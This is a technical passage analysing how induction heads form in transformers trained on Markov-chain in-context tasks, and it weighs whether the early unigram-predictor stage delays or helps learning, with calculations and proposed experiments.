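Real networks start with small random weights, and a simple calculation connects the two accounts for this case. Suppose β is the product of three equal factors u, and the loss falls at a rate g as β grows. Then du/dt = g u², and u grows from ε to 1 in the time

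(1/ε − 1) / g.

If β were a single number, it would grow from 0 to 1 in time 1/g, so the slope sets the basic timescale, which grows as T/log T. Small initial weights multiply this timescale by 9 for ε = 0.1 and by 99 for ε = 0.01. Training networks with plain gradient descent at several sequence lengths and initial weight sizes would show whether the two effects multiply. The calculation also fits the finding that β did not grow linearly in networks with small initial weights, since u³ does not grow linearly either.

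The T/log T law is weaker evidence for a slope than it seems. Without the linear terms, only the product term βδ would remain, and its coefficient, k, also shrinks as (log T)/T. If β and δ both start at 0.01, they grow as e^(kt) and reach 1 at about t = 4.6/k. With the linear term in β restored and both starting at zero, β grows as sinh(kt) and reaches 1 at t = 0.88/k. The plateau is about five times as long without the slope, but its length grows with T in the same way. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* finds that induction heads emerge more slowly with longer contexts, but this is also consistent with both cases.

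The early growth of β is better evidence. In the simulations by Gibson and colleagues, β started at zero and grew in proportion to time, which requires a slope. The direction of training is also evidence of a slope. On a saddle without one, chance would decide whether β and δ both became positive or both negative, and only the positive direction leads to an induction head. All five SA-transformer runs that Gibson and colleagues plot reached the bigram predictor, as did all ten transformers that Edelman and colleagues trained with different seeds. If each run had an even chance of taking the negative direction and could not reverse, the probability of all ten succeeding would be about one in a thousand.

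This evidence for linear growth comes from a reduced model under plain gradient descent. A variation on the resampling experiment could test ordinary transformers. It would sometimes replace the second-to-last token with a state other than the one to be predicted, instead of resampling it at random. The direct push on δ would then be negative, so layer one should at first attend less to the previous token, and attend more to it only after β has grown. AdamW rescales gradients but keeps their sign, so the test would also work where the scaling law fails.

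### Which layer moves first

In the published minimal model of Edelman and colleagues, layer two has to change first, because layer one's gradient is zero until W has an identity part. In the SA-transformer, both layers change from the start. Nichani and colleagues chose to train layer one first in their proof, but layer two already matches slightly when training begins. In all three, therefore, matching in layer two strengthens the signal for layer one. The product term βδ expresses the same dependence.

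The remaining disagreement is about whether layer one gets any useful signal before layer two matches. It would have to come through layer one's direct path to the output, which the minimal model lacks. One could train the transformers of Edelman and colleagues with layer one's output still passed to layer two but subtracted just before the final map. If layer one still favoured odd distances early in training, the signal would have to come through layer two. If the pattern disappeared or came later, the direct path probably produced it.

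The order is hard to see in an ordinary transformer because even strong matching has little effect while layer one attends evenly. With β = 5, a matching position gets e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of any other if layer one copies the previous token exactly. If layer one averages evenly, the previous token makes up only a hundredth of what position 100 has copied, and the same β raises that position's relative weight by a factor of only e^0.05, or about 1.05. The induction-head measure that Gibson and colleagues use for their full transformer has the same problem. It sums layer two's attention to positions that follow earlier occurrences of the current state, and this sum stays near chance until layer one starts to copy.

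A better measurement would be to take a network from the middle of the plateau and force its first layer to attend only to the previous token, without further training. The attention in layer two would then show how strongly that layer has learned to match. If layer two is largely finished before layer one starts, it should already attend much more to the matching positions than to the others. If the layers develop together, β should still be of order one at most until shortly before the drop.

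The two-step proofs don't settle which layer learns faster. In the first version of their paper, Edelman and colleagues report that the first step needs a learning rate an order of magnitude larger than the second. In the published version, they report that the second step needs a much larger learning rate than the first. They connect both results with the slow second phase. The two proofs use different models and losses, so the reversal suggests that the required learning rates depend more on these choices than on any general property of transformers.

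### Whether training has to pass through the unigram predictor

The first minimal model of Edelman and colleagues spent little time near the unigram predictor during training. This is probably not because the model represents that predictor poorly. Its scores are proportional to token counts, so the softmax produces probabilities that only approximate the token frequencies, but the error can be small. For two states with frequencies of 0.8 and 0.2, a reasonable scaling of the scores gives 0.77 and 0.23, which raises the loss by only about 0.003 nats.

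The large early steps in W are a more likely reason. While the look-back weights are flat, the model's scores are roughly token counts, whatever W contains, so the model can briefly come close to the unigram predictor. But the diagonal of W quickly becomes large enough for layer one to learn about the previous token. Retraining the first model with smaller steps for W alone would test this explanation.

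*Unveiling Induction Heads* shows that a different training procedure can remove the usual learning stages. In it, Chen, Sheen and colleagues study the same kind of in-context prediction task, with a feed-forward network that selects which earlier tokens to match. Varre and colleagues point out that the usual stages disappear because the heads attend to different tokens from the start and training follows three fixed phases. The model therefore doesn't have to start from even attention and learn which head should copy which token.

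This result counts against simplicity as a cause in its own right. The unigram predictor is just as simple whichever tokens the heads attend to at first, so if its simplicity were why gradient descent led to it, the unigram stage should still appear from a different starting point. Zhang and colleagues found something similar in simpler networks, where large random initial weights generally removed the stages. "Simplicity bias" describes the usual order well, but the starting point explains much of that order, because an ordinary network begins close to the unigram predictor.

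Chen and colleagues changed the architecture, the initial weights and the training schedule together, so we can't tell from their result which change matters most. A cleaner experiment would change only the SA-transformer's starting point, setting δ to 10 and leaving β at zero. At T = 1,024, layer one would then give the previous token about 96 per cent of its attention. Layer two would still attend evenly and produce the unigram predictor, so a preference for simple predictors could still keep the network at the unigram stage.

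The theory of Gibson and colleagues implies that it would leave quickly. With even attention in layer one, the push on β is w_C I H_T/T. With exact copying, every matching position carries the full signal instead of a share of 1/r, and the same calculation gives

push on β = w_C I.

The push is now T/H_T times as large, or about 136 times at T = 1,024, and it no longer shrinks as sequences get longer. If the model still stayed at the unigram loss for a long time in this experiment, that would be strong evidence for a preference that the current theory doesn't include.

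### Which part holds up the rest

In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested which parts an induction head depends on. They clamped subsets of activations throughout training, controlling their values while the rest of the network learned. They identified three subcircuits whose interaction drives the formation of the induction head and produces the sudden drop in the loss. These subcircuits also helped explain how the data affect the timing of the drop.

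This kind of interaction fits the accounts of Edelman and colleagues and of Gibson and colleagues, because both involve feedback between the layers. It fits less well with the idea that one slow component alone determines the length of the plateau. But the induction heads in these experiments match and copy, and the experiments don't measure how long a network stays at the unigram predictor in the Markov task. Researchers could apply the same method to that task by supplying one half of the circuit and measuring how long the other half takes to form.

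The two accounts predict very different results for such an experiment. In the minimal model with two states, supplying the copying would only double the signal for matching, raising the identity part of the gain in W from 0.034 with flat look-back weights to 0.068 with exact copying. In the SA-transformer, it would multiply the signal by 136 at T = 1,024. The predictions differ because the minimal model can strengthen its matching by rescaling all token counts together, whereas the softmax in the SA-transformer's second layer cancels any common scale.

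Slowing one layer would be another test. Take the simplified growth equations for the plateau, dβ/dt = k e^δ and dδ/dt = k β e^δ, and multiply the learning rate of either layer by ρ. The plateau then lasts

√(π / (2ρ)) / k,

and this is the same whichever layer is slowed. A layer that learns at a quarter of its normal speed would double the plateau. If layer two instead finished early and the network spent the plateau waiting for layer one, slowing layer one would lengthen the plateau almost in proportion, and slowing layer two would hardly matter.

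| Intervention, with plain gradient descent | Layer two largely finishes first | Both layers grow together |
|---|---|---|
| Supply exact copying from the start (T = 1,024) | Signal for matching about 2 times as strong | Signal for matching about 136 times as strong |
| Slow layer one by a factor of four | Plateau nearly 4 times as long | Plateau about 2 times as long |
| Slow layer two by a factor of four | Plateau hardly longer | Plateau about 2 times as long |

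Gibson and colleagues carried out part of the second test by slowing the learning of previous-token attention in their full transformer. The bigram stage came later, so layer two cannot be the only bottleneck. However, both columns of the table predict a delay, and the shift in the boundary between memorising and counting doesn't show how many times longer the plateau became. Slowing layer two by the same amount would be more informative, because the two columns differ on whether that delay would be large.

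These tests need networks without perceptrons, because Gibson and colleagues found that a wide network with perceptrons can reach the bigram predictor without an induction head. Clamping or slowing the matching in such a network could cause it to learn a different circuit, and the time to the bigram loss would then measure how fast that circuit forms.

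## The case that the unigram stage delays the circuit

Edelman and colleagues suspect that networks take longer to reach the bigram predictor partly because they learn the unigram predictor first, and they call the unigram predictor a likely distractor. But the pause may only reflect the time the network's two layers need to develop, in which case it might last just as long if token frequencies were useless. To test their idea, they trained networks on chains where token frequencies do not help prediction, and these networks reached the bigram predictor sooner.

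This result is evidence of a delay only if the altered chains don't make the induction head easier to learn for some other reason. The two versions of the paper use different designs, and only the second comes close to meeting this condition.

### From useful to useless token frequencies

The first version uses two-state chains and a parameter p between 0 and 1. For each chain, the procedure draws a number x uniformly between 0 and 1. It then draws y uniformly from the range within 0.2 of

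x + p(1 − 2x),

and moves it to 0 or 1 if it falls outside those limits. One row of P gives state 1 the probability x and the other gives it the probability y, with a coin toss deciding which row is which.

At p = 0, y is close to x, so the two rows are nearly the same and counting tokens is close to optimal. At p = 1, y is close to 1 − x, which makes the chain nearly doubly stochastic and token frequencies nearly useless. (The colour scale in the paper's plot seems to run the other way, from 0 for useless token frequencies to 1 for optimal ones.)

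Edelman and colleagues trained transformers on several of these distributions and tested them all on the original one, where both rows are independent uniform draws. The less the token frequencies helped in training, the faster the networks learned. When token frequencies gave almost no help, the networks did not stay long on an intermediate plateau.

However, p also controls how strongly each token depends on the previous one. The mean of λ² measures this dependence. The paper doesn't calculate it, but it follows from the recipe. It is 0.012 at p = 0, 0.097 at p = ½ and 0.333 at p = 1, compared with 0.167 for the original distribution. So the statistical signal that an induction head uses is about 28 times as large at p = 1 as at p = 0.

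At p = 0, learning the bigram predictor would barely lower a network's loss. With exact probabilities, the bigram predictor's loss would be only about 0.006 nats lower than the unigram predictor's, and having to estimate one more free probability adds back about 0.005 nats with 100 tokens. A network trained on these chains and tested on the original distribution will therefore look slow whether or not the unigram predictor interferes with learning. The comparison is more informative near p = 1, where networks learned quickly, but these chains also have twice the mean λ² of the original ones.

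### The gradient when a = b

Edelman and colleagues support the experiment with a calculation for the linear version of their minimal model. They set a = b, which makes every chain doubly stochastic, and draw this shared value uniformly between 0 and 1.

When a and b are independent, the first step of gradient descent pulls the look-back weights v towards the current token, and thus towards the unigram setting. The strength of this pull depends on the factor 0.114, the amount by which agreement between distant tokens exceeds chance.

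When a = b, distant tokens agree exactly half the time, and the factor 0.114 becomes zero. Only nearby tokens still contribute. Two tokens d steps apart agree with probability (1 + λᵈ)/2, and the average of λᵈ is 1/(d + 1) for even d and zero for odd d. This leaves

gain in v_n ∝ ½ Σ_q Σ_d 1/(d + 1),

where q runs from 1 to T − n and d runs over the even numbers from 2 to q. For 100 tokens, the gain for the current token falls from about 574 to 74, in the same units. Its lead over the previous token falls from about 11 to 1. The strong pull towards the unigram setting is therefore gone, and what remains of it is about a twelfth of the original preference.

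The paper gives a different formula for the remainder, −(T − n)/2, which would make the gain slightly negative. This formula has λ − 1 where the equation it comes from has λ. Correcting it changes the sign of a small term but not the conclusion that the main pull disappears.

The same calculation gives a less favourable result for layer two. When T = 100, independent a and b raise the diagonal entries of W by about 78 and the off-diagonal entries by about 20, in units of c times the learning rate, so the identity part of W grows by about 58. With a = b, W moves straight towards the identity matrix, because the off-diagonal entries gain nothing, but the diagonal entries gain only about 16. The gap widens with longer sequences, because the gain grows as T log T when a = b and as T² otherwise. In this model, removing the unigram signal removes a misleading pull on layer one but also slows the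 start of layer two.

The benefit for layer one also appears only in the linear model. In the published version, where v passes through a softmax, the first step leaves v unchanged for every distribution of chains, so there is no pull on v to remove.

### A stronger signal for the induction head

Setting a = b also makes neighbouring tokens more informative about each other, which Edelman and colleagues don't discuss. If Gibson and colleagues are right, this alone should shorten the plateau.

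In their theory, the induction head forms from two weak statistical biases. For two states, the direct push on the previous-token attention δ is proportional to the mean of λ², where λ = a + b − 1. This mean is 1/6 when a and b are independent and 1/3 when a = b, so setting them equal doubles the push. Independent draws often offset each other, with one row favouring staying and the other favouring switching, which cannot happen when a = b.

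The main push on the matching attention β is proportional to the mean of 2λ²π₁π₂. This mean rises from 0.068 when a and b are independent to 0.167 when a = b, because λ² is larger on average and the two states are equally frequent, which gives π₁π₂ its highest value, ¼. The smaller correction to this push is −0.023 when a and b are independent and zero when a = b, so the net push on β rises from 0.045 to 0.167.

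| Two-state chains | Push on δ | Main push on β | Net push on β |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b independent | 0.167 | 0.068 | 0.045 |
| a = b, between 0 and 1 | 0.333 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| a = b, between 0.24 and 0.76 | 0.090 | 0.045 | 0.045 |

If β controls the speed of learning, a push 3.7 times as strong should shorten the plateau by a factor of about 3.7 under plain gradient descent. Without the correction, the factor is still about 2.5. The minimal model also has this confound. In its softmax version, the signal that singles out the previous token in the second step rises from 0.034 to 0.083 for the same strength of matching in layer two.

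All of this could happen without the unigram predictor interfering with the network's learning. We would expect faster learning on doubly stochastic chains even if the unigram stage were harmless, so the first experiment doesn't show whether that stage causes a delay.

A fairer comparison would use the chains in the last row of the table, where a = b is drawn uniformly between 0.24 and 0.76. Token frequencies are still useless there, but neither push is stronger than in the original task. If networks still left the plateau sooner on these chains, a stronger bigram signal could not explain it. The test should use plain gradient descent because AdamW rescales gradients, so the strength of a push is a poor predictor of how fast the network learns.

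### Adding sequences that reward only counting

The published version of the paper has a better design, with two kinds of three-state chains. Some are uniformly random doubly stochastic chains. The others are drawn from what Edelman and colleagues call the unigram distribution. In these chains, all rows of the transition matrix P are the same random distribution, so counting tokens is the best method.

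Some networks were trained only on doubly stochastic chains. Others were trained on a random mixture, with 75 per cent of the sequences from doubly stochastic chains and 25 per cent from the unigram distribution. Test loss was again measured on the original distribution of chains.

The horizontal axis of Edelman and colleagues' plot counts only the doubly stochastic sequences, up to about 125,000. By that point, a network in the mixture group has also seen about 42,000 unigram sequences. With batches of 64, it has received about 2,600 updates, compared with about 1,950 in the other group. Despite the additional training, the mixture networks reached a low loss later. The paper shows the delay as a gap between two curves and doesn't give a number for it.

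Most plots in the paper's main text show a single random seed. In their plain-language account, Edelman and colleagues report the same comparison for four-state chains, with ten seeds per group and 95 per cent confidence intervals. For each seed, both groups received the same doubly stochastic sequences. The mixture networks were again slower, so the delay is unlikely to be an accident of initialization or of particular sequences. They conclude that the unigram solution hinders learning rather than helping it.

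When networks were trained only on doubly stochastic chains, where token frequencies don't help prediction, the loss dropped once instead of twice. These networks still formed an induction head and predicted well on the original distribution. A network can therefore form the circuit without first learning from useful token frequencies.

The mixture networks reached a slightly lower final loss on the original distribution, but this is probably due more to the test than to the circuit. A doubly stochastic matrix has fewer free probabilities than an ordinary one, and the best predictor for such chains uses this constraint. With two states and a = b, for example, it estimates a single probability from the repeats of both states, which is wrong for a chain whose states repeat with different probabilities. Training on unigram sequences as well discourages the network from relying on the constraint.

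### What the mixture controls for

The mixture design largely removes the problem of signal strength. Both groups learn about transitions from the same kind of chain, and in the four-state experiment they learn from the same sequences. The unigram sequences don't strengthen or weaken the two biases, because their tokens are independent, which makes both biases zero.

They do dilute the gradient. Each update averages over its batch, and only three quarters of the batch now teaches the network about transitions. The average push towards the induction head is therefore three quarters as strong per update. However, the mixture network also makes four thirds as many updates for the same number of doubly stochastic sequences, and

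¾ × 4/3 = 1.

Under plain gradient descent with small steps, the choice of horizontal axis corrects exactly for dilution, so any remaining delay would have to come from the gradients of the unigram sequences. The growth equations of Gibson and colleagues predict no delay in this case, at least when the readout weights are the same in both groups.

But Edelman and colleagues used AdamW, for which the correction is not exact. On a plateau, the gradient size by which AdamW divides each step mostly reflects random variation between batches. Suppose that the gradient from a unigram sequence is typically m times as large as the gradient from a doubly stochastic one. The mixture network then needs

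√(¾ + ¼m²)

times as many doubly stochastic sequences to receive the same total push. For m = 1, there is no delay. For m = 2, the network needs 32 per cent more, and for m = 3, 73 per cent more. If the unigram sequences have smaller gradients, it needs fewer. The value of m could differ between parameters and change during training, and the paper doesn't report gradient sizes.

Large early gradients could also slow later learning. At first, the network predicts nearly uniformly, which is a poor prediction for most unigram sequences, so these sequences may produce large gradients. With the default settings of PyTorch, the library used in these experiments, the optimiser's running average includes gradients from about the last thousand updates, a large part of an ordinary plateau. The delay could therefore come from smaller steps after the early learning, rather than from any conflict between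 the two predictors.

Repeating the comparison with plain gradient descent would remove these effects. Another control would keep AdamW but replace the unigram sequences with sequences of independent tokens in which all states are equally likely. These contain no information about transitions, and counting their tokens would not improve the network's predictions. If they caused the same delay, the usefulness of token frequencies would not explain it. If they caused a shorter delay, the difference would be a better measure of how much the unigram predictor delays the circuit.

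The unigram sequences also slightly penalize the final circuit, because counting transitions uses the context less efficiently than counting tokens when tokens are independent. By the rule of thumb for estimation error, the bigram predictor is about 0.02 nats worse than the unigram predictor on a three-state unigram sequence of 100 tokens, and the difference is larger in shorter contexts. A network trained on the mixture has to balance this extra loss against the benefit of matching on the other sequences. This conflict is rare with ordinary random chains, because almost all of them have transitions worth learning.

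The mixture experiment is therefore good evidence that adding unigram sequences slowed these networks, but weaker evidence that the unigram stage slows learning on ordinary chains. It tests only one mixing ratio, and it puts two signals that ordinary chains combine into separate sequences. A network trained on the original task never has to distinguish between two kinds of sequence.

### Competition for the gradient

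A delay is easier to believe because Gibson and colleagues describe a way for one predictor to hold back another. In networks trained on a fixed set of K chains, an induction head competes with a circuit that memorises the set.

They treat the network's output as a mixture of two circuits. If circuit A gives the true next state the probability p_A, and circuit B gives it p_B, the network gives it

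p = ϑ p_A + (1 − ϑ) p_B,

where ϑ, between 0 and 1, is the network's reliance on A. With the loss −ln p, gradient descent changes ϑ in proportion to (p_A − p_B)/p. The network therefore comes to rely more on whichever circuit already predicts better.

The same weights multiply the gradients inside the circuits, by ϑ for A's parameters and by 1 − ϑ for B's. At ϑ = 0.9, B's factor is one ninth of A's. If ϑ changes faster than the circuits develop, a small early lead can determine which circuit dominates, even if the other would have predicted better once complete.

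This account explains why the boundary near K = 94 roughly doubled when Gibson and colleagues slowed previous-token attention, and rose about tenfold when they sped up memorisation. Both results come from four seeds. With more chains, memorising takes longer while the induction head develops at about the same speed. If K is large enough, the induction head can therefore still develop before the model memorises the chains, even after either change.

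This argument does not apply to the unigram predictor, even though that predictor also forms early and ends up inferior. The argument assumes that the two circuits have separate parameters, but the unigram predictor shares its parameters with the induction head. In the SA-transformer, the path through layer two alone provides a third of the unigram prediction on the plateau, and the same path later becomes the induction head. Training does not push the readout away from this path in the meantime, because the other two active paths do no better.

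Sharing the output among three paths weakens the push on β, which is proportional to the readout weight of the path through layer two. If this path supplied the whole prediction from the start, the push would be three times as strong. The plateau would then be a third as long in the simplified growth equations, where its length is inversely proportional to the push. Competition could therefore lengthen the plateau by at most a factor of about three. It could not stop the induction head from forming, because the unigram predictor can't improve any further. Once β and δ begin to sharpen the attention, the path through layer two predicts better than the others, and the competition favours it.

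This fits the observed outcomes. Near K = 94, some networks had formed no induction head by the end of training, whereas all ten of Edelman and colleagues' three-state networks, which were trained on fresh chains, formed one.

Circuits can also compete through the errors that they correct, even if they share all their parameters. The gradient depends on the difference between the network's prediction and the true probabilities. If the unigram predictor removes part of that difference, less remains to drive the rest of the learning. In the minimal model, this effect could be large. The diagonal of W first grows because of errors that token counting can correct. While the network predicts uniformly, the identity part of the leading gain in W is 0.034. If the network already predicted the exact token frequencies while v was still flat, the same calculation would give

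Σ_i π_m π_l π_i (P_mi − π_i)

for the gain in W(m, l), and averaging over random two-state chains would leave an identity part of only about 0.004.

In the minimal model, a network that perfected the unigram predictor before layer two began matching would lose about nine tenths of the signal for matching. This is the most direct mechanism for a delay, but it may not apply to transformers, because it depends on W rescaling all token counts together, and the softmax in a transformer's second layer cancels that effect. Gibson and colleagues calculate the push on β at the unigram predictor itself, after the network has corrected these errors, and find that it is still positive.

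### An earlier study of syntax

The idea that an early solution can hold back later learning is older than these experiments. Edelman and colleagues cite *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (2023), in which Angelica Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues studied masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words. During training, some attention heads abruptly began to follow the syntactic relations between words, and the loss fell steeply. Chen and colleagues then encouraged or suppressed this attention pattern during training. The models needed it to develop grammatical abilities, but briefly suppressing it improved the final model, which suggests that it competed with other useful features. The later experiments on Markov chains have the advantage of exact formulas for the competing predictors. But neither group suppressed the unigram predictor directly. Edelman and colleagues changed the data,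 and Gibson and colleagues changed the speed of the induction head and its memorising rival. A penalty on outputs too close to the unigram predictor would suppress it directly while leaving the chains, and therefore the strength of the bigram signal, unchanged.

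## The case that the early stage helps

In some learning problems, learning a partial solution first helps a model reach the full solution sooner, even though training plateaus at the partial one. If the unigram predictor is such a partial solution, removing the cause of the plateau would slow learning.

### Why partial solutions can speed up learning

Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz developed a theory of when this happens (*SGD learning on neural networks*, 2023). They consider a fully connected network with d inputs and a target function that depends on only a few of them. In the simplest case, each input is independently +1 or −1. Every function of such inputs can be written as a weighted sum of products of inputs, such as x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃.

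Their measure of difficulty, the leap, depends on how these products build on one another. When the products are put in order, each one introduces some number of new inputs. The leap is the largest of these numbers, for the order that makes the largest number as small as possible. In the example, each product adds one input to those before it, so the leap is 1. A function made up of only x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, because it introduces all three inputs at once.

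Abbe and colleagues conjecture that training time grows as

d^max(leap, 2),

up to logarithmic factors.

| Target function | Leap | Growth of training time | Value for d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ | 1 | d² | 10,000 |
| x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ | 2 | d² | 10,000 |
| x₁x₂x₃ | 3 | d³ | 1,000,000 |

The first function contains every term in the third, plus others, yet a network should learn it about a hundred times faster. Consider a single hidden neuron with small weights w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on. To leading order, the product x₁x₂x₃ gives w₁ a gradient proportional to w₂w₃, which is only 0.01 when d = 100 and the initial weights are about 0.1. The term x₁ gives w₁ a gradient of order one, so w₁ grows quickly. Once w₁ is large, the term x₁x₂ gives w₂ a gradient proportional to w₁, and once w₂ has grown too, x₁x₂x₃ gives w₃ a gradient proportional to w₁w₂.

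Abbe and colleagues prove a version of the conjecture for two-layer networks learning a class of functions of Gaussian inputs, under technical assumptions about how gradient descent runs. In their proof, the network learns the relevant inputs in sequence, moving from one saddle to the next, so training can plateau even on a function with a small leap. A plateau at the unigram loss is therefore not, by itself, evidence that the unigram predictor delays learning.

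### Is the unigram predictor such a step?

Edelman and colleagues cite this theory but think their own case is different. They say that partial solutions can speed up learning, but that the unigram predictor looks more like a distractor. They base this on experiments in which networks learned sooner on chains where token frequencies were useless, and later when extra sequences made counting tokens useful. They don't compare the parts of the two predictors, though the analogy with the leap depends on that comparison.

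Some of the stages described earlier build on one another. The trigram circuit needs the previous-token copying that a head learns in the bigram stage, and the memorising unigram predictor reuses the ordinary unigram predictor's sequence average.

A network moving from unigram to bigram prediction can keep only part of what it has learned. It has to replace the even attention in layer one entirely, but the induction head in layer two still averages tokens, with different weights, and passes the average to the output. Both predictors use the same map from this average to a prediction, and a network that starts near the uniform predictor has to learn that map.

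This part matters because the attention scores get no gradient from an average that the output doesn't use. In Gibson and colleagues' expansion of the loss around the plateau, the path through layer two has weight w_C in the output and contributes terms in w_Cβ and w_Cβδ. The gain from counting tokens depends on the output weight but not on β or δ. Together, the three terms have the form of the staircase x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, with parameters in place of inputs. This is only an analogy, since the leap is defined for inputs, but it is about as strong a case as can be made for the unigram stage.

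A simplified calculation shows how much the first step might be worth. Let u be the strength with which layer two's average reaches the output, and leave δ out. If counting tokens is useful, u quickly rises to about 1, and β then grows at some rate k and reaches 1 at time 1/k. If counting is useless, u and β can grow only through each other:

du/dt = kβ and dβ/dt = ku.

Starting from u = 0.01 and β = 0, β now reaches 1 at time 5.3/k. Without the unigram signal, learning takes about five times as long.

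A factor of five is probably too high for the chains in the experiments. Even in a doubly stochastic chain, the most recent tokens make the counts slightly informative, which gives u a weak push. Larger initial weights also shrink the factor, and AdamW weakens the effect further by rescaling small gradients. The networks that Edelman and colleagues trained only on doubly stochastic chains still learned the output map, and soon enough to finish early. This suggests that the output map wasn't the slow part, but it doesn't rule out some help from token frequencies, because those chains also carried a stronger bigram signal in the two-state experiment.

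### Signals that come from even attention

Gibson and colleagues' theory provides a second argument. In it, β starts growing from layer one's even attention, and the direct push on δ comes mainly from the path through layer one alone. Both help the circuit start to form, although it later stops using them.

Gibson and colleagues call these pushes "fortuitously oriented" because nothing about the unigram predictor guarantees that they point towards an induction head. For random Markov chains they do, and they reliably carry the network across a flat region of the loss. The researchers speculate that something similar could explain why pre-training on synthetic data, even data unrelated to language, can speed up the training of large language models, but their experiments don't show this.

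These pushes could come from the unigram predictor or just from the even attention that an untrained network already has. We can separate the two in the SA-transformer because its attention is even from the first update and only the readout changes during the first drop in the loss.

Under the logarithmic loss, the value of a small shift of attention towards state j is proportional to the path's weight divided by the probability the network gives to j. With ten equally frequent states, this ratio is about 3.33 both at the start (0.25/0.075) and on the plateau (0.333/0.1) for every state except the current one, for which it rises from 0.77 to 3.33.

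The push on β comes mostly from other states, so it starts at more than 90% of its later strength, and learning the unigram predictor adds almost nothing to it. The push on δ comes mostly from states that repeat, and by a rough calculation it is about three times as strong on the plateau as at the start. The first stage helps here, but it does so by teaching the network to stop overpredicting repeats, which any good predictor would have to do.

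The path through layer one also has a drawback, because it takes a share of the output from the path that will become the induction head. Restoring the direct push on δ to the simplified growth equations shortens the plateau by about 8 per cent for ten states and T = 1,024. Without the path through layer one, this push would disappear, but the push on β would be 1.5 times as strong if the two remaining paths shared the output equally. The plateau would then be a little more than a quarter shorter than it is with the path.

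The balance is less unfavourable if β grows ten times more slowly, as it should when each state has its own matching parameter. The direct push then saves about 20 per cent, and removing the path through layer one would shorten the plateau by about a sixth. In both cases, the path supplies the first push towards the previous token, but the network would form the circuit sooner without it.

A similar objection applies to the claim that spreading attention evenly helps, since that depends on the alternative. It gives the first layer a better start than attending to a fixed, distant token, which would leave the second layer almost nothing to match on, but a poor start compared with already attending to the previous token.

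### A proof that uses ordinary chains first

In the first version of their paper, Edelman and colleagues prove that two steps of gradient descent take the linear minimal model to the bigram predictor if the second step uses different chains from the first. The first step uses chains with informative token frequencies, and training on them helps the model learn. Edelman and colleagues compare this to curriculum learning, in which a network trains on examples in a planned order.

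The first step uses ordinary two-state chains, with a and b drawn independently between 0 and 1. The learning rate is of order 1/T², small enough that the look-back weights v hardly move. W gains a uniform part and a diagonal part, as described under the first explanation, and nearly all of this gain arises because token frequencies help predict the next token.

In the second step, a and b are equal, with their shared value drawn uniformly from ½ − ε to ½ + ε, so token frequencies no longer help predict the next token. The learning rate is of order 1/T, and a weight decay coefficient of 1 erases the old weights during the update. The diagonal part of W learned in the first step still contributes to the update of v, because the gradient for v depends on the old weights.

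The range is narrow to isolate the previous token. When a = b, the signal for looking n steps back is proportional to the average of λⁿ⁺¹, where λ = 2a − 1 lies between −2ε and 2ε. This average is zero when n is even, which includes the current token (n = 0). It is (2ε)²/3 for one step back and (2ε)⁴/5 for three steps back. With ε = 0.1, the one-step signal is about 42 times the three-step signal. On ordinary chains, the ratio in this model is only about 1.2, and the uniform part of W also pulls towards the current token.

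Both W and v thus end up close to their bigram settings. The model's scores are transition counts multiplied by a number of order ε⁴, plus an error of order ε⁶, in the limit of long sequences. (The paper splits the factor ε⁴ into ε for W and ε³ for v. Averaging correctly over the chains gives ε² for each, but the product is the same.)

This does not show that the unigram stage helps, because the proof doesn't need the unigram signal. The first step does use that signal to create the diagonal in W that layer one needs. But Edelman and colleagues also calculate the first step for chains with a = b, and W still gains a diagonal, though it is smaller and requires a larger learning rate. By the same reasoning as in their proof, two steps on near-uniform chains alone should reach the bigram predictor, with smaller weights but the same preference for the previous token.

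Token frequencies help through the gradient they produce, for a single step, in a model that hasn't yet learned to use them. The model also never has to predict well from token frequencies along the way. A minimal model that had already settled at the unigram predictor would have little of this gradient signal left.

The second step works as well as it does because the token frequencies are gone. In the later version of the proof, Edelman and colleagues keep the same distribution of chains in both steps and get a mixture of transition counts and token counts instead of transition counts alone. If anything, the curriculum suggests that the unigram signal helps layer two start learning but interferes once layer one has to learn, which partly supports both sides.

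Even the useful half of this may not carry over to transformers. In the later proof for mixed chains, the chains with equal rows supply nearly all of the gradient in the first step, yet adding such chains slowed the transformers down, perhaps because of the softmax in their second layer. The paper reports this comparison only for transformers. Repeating it with the minimal model would take little compute. If the mixture sped that model up, the proof would describe a benefit that transformers don't share.

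### Rivals that share parts, and mixtures of tasks

A clearer precedent for a competing strategy that helps comes from outside the Markov task. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025), in *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, studied networks in which in-context learning appears during training and later gives way to a hybrid strategy, which relies on both the context and associations stored in the weights. The two strategies compete, but they share subcircuits. In this setting, in-context learning emerged quickly only because the hybrid strategy was slowly developing at the same time.

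This shows that one strategy can help another while competing with it, so evidence of competition in the Markov task doesn't settle whether the early stage helps. But in that study the final strategy helps a temporary one, whereas in the Markov task the temporary strategy would have to help the final one. It also matters which parts the two strategies share. The unigram predictor and the induction head share the averaging in layer two and the map to the output, which networks learn during the first drop in the loss. They don't share the copying and matching, which take the rest of the time to learn.

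The same distinction may explain a conflict between two results on mixed training data. *Task Diversity Shortens the ICL Plateau* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2024) found that training on several in-context learning tasks at once shortened the plateaus, although the network had more to learn. Edelman and colleagues mixed two kinds of sequence and found a longer delay. But the sequences they added required neither copying nor matching, so the network got no extra training on the parts it learns slowly.

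A closer counterpart would add sequences for which one of these parts is useful in another way. For example, each token could usually repeat the token two places earlier. Attention to the previous token in layer one would then help directly, because the token before the current one is usually the next token. If such sequences shortened the plateau on ordinary chains and sequences with equal rows lengthened it, the benefit of a mixture would depend on what its sequences have in common, not on diversity itself.

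### Experiments that would decide

The two comparisons below are absent from both versions of Edelman and colleagues' paper and from the main text of Gibson and colleagues' paper.

One way to test whether the early stage helps is to start some networks from a trained unigram model and others from scratch. On ordinary chains this would show little, because a network that starts from scratch reaches the unigram predictor almost immediately. The head start could save only the short time before the first drop in loss.

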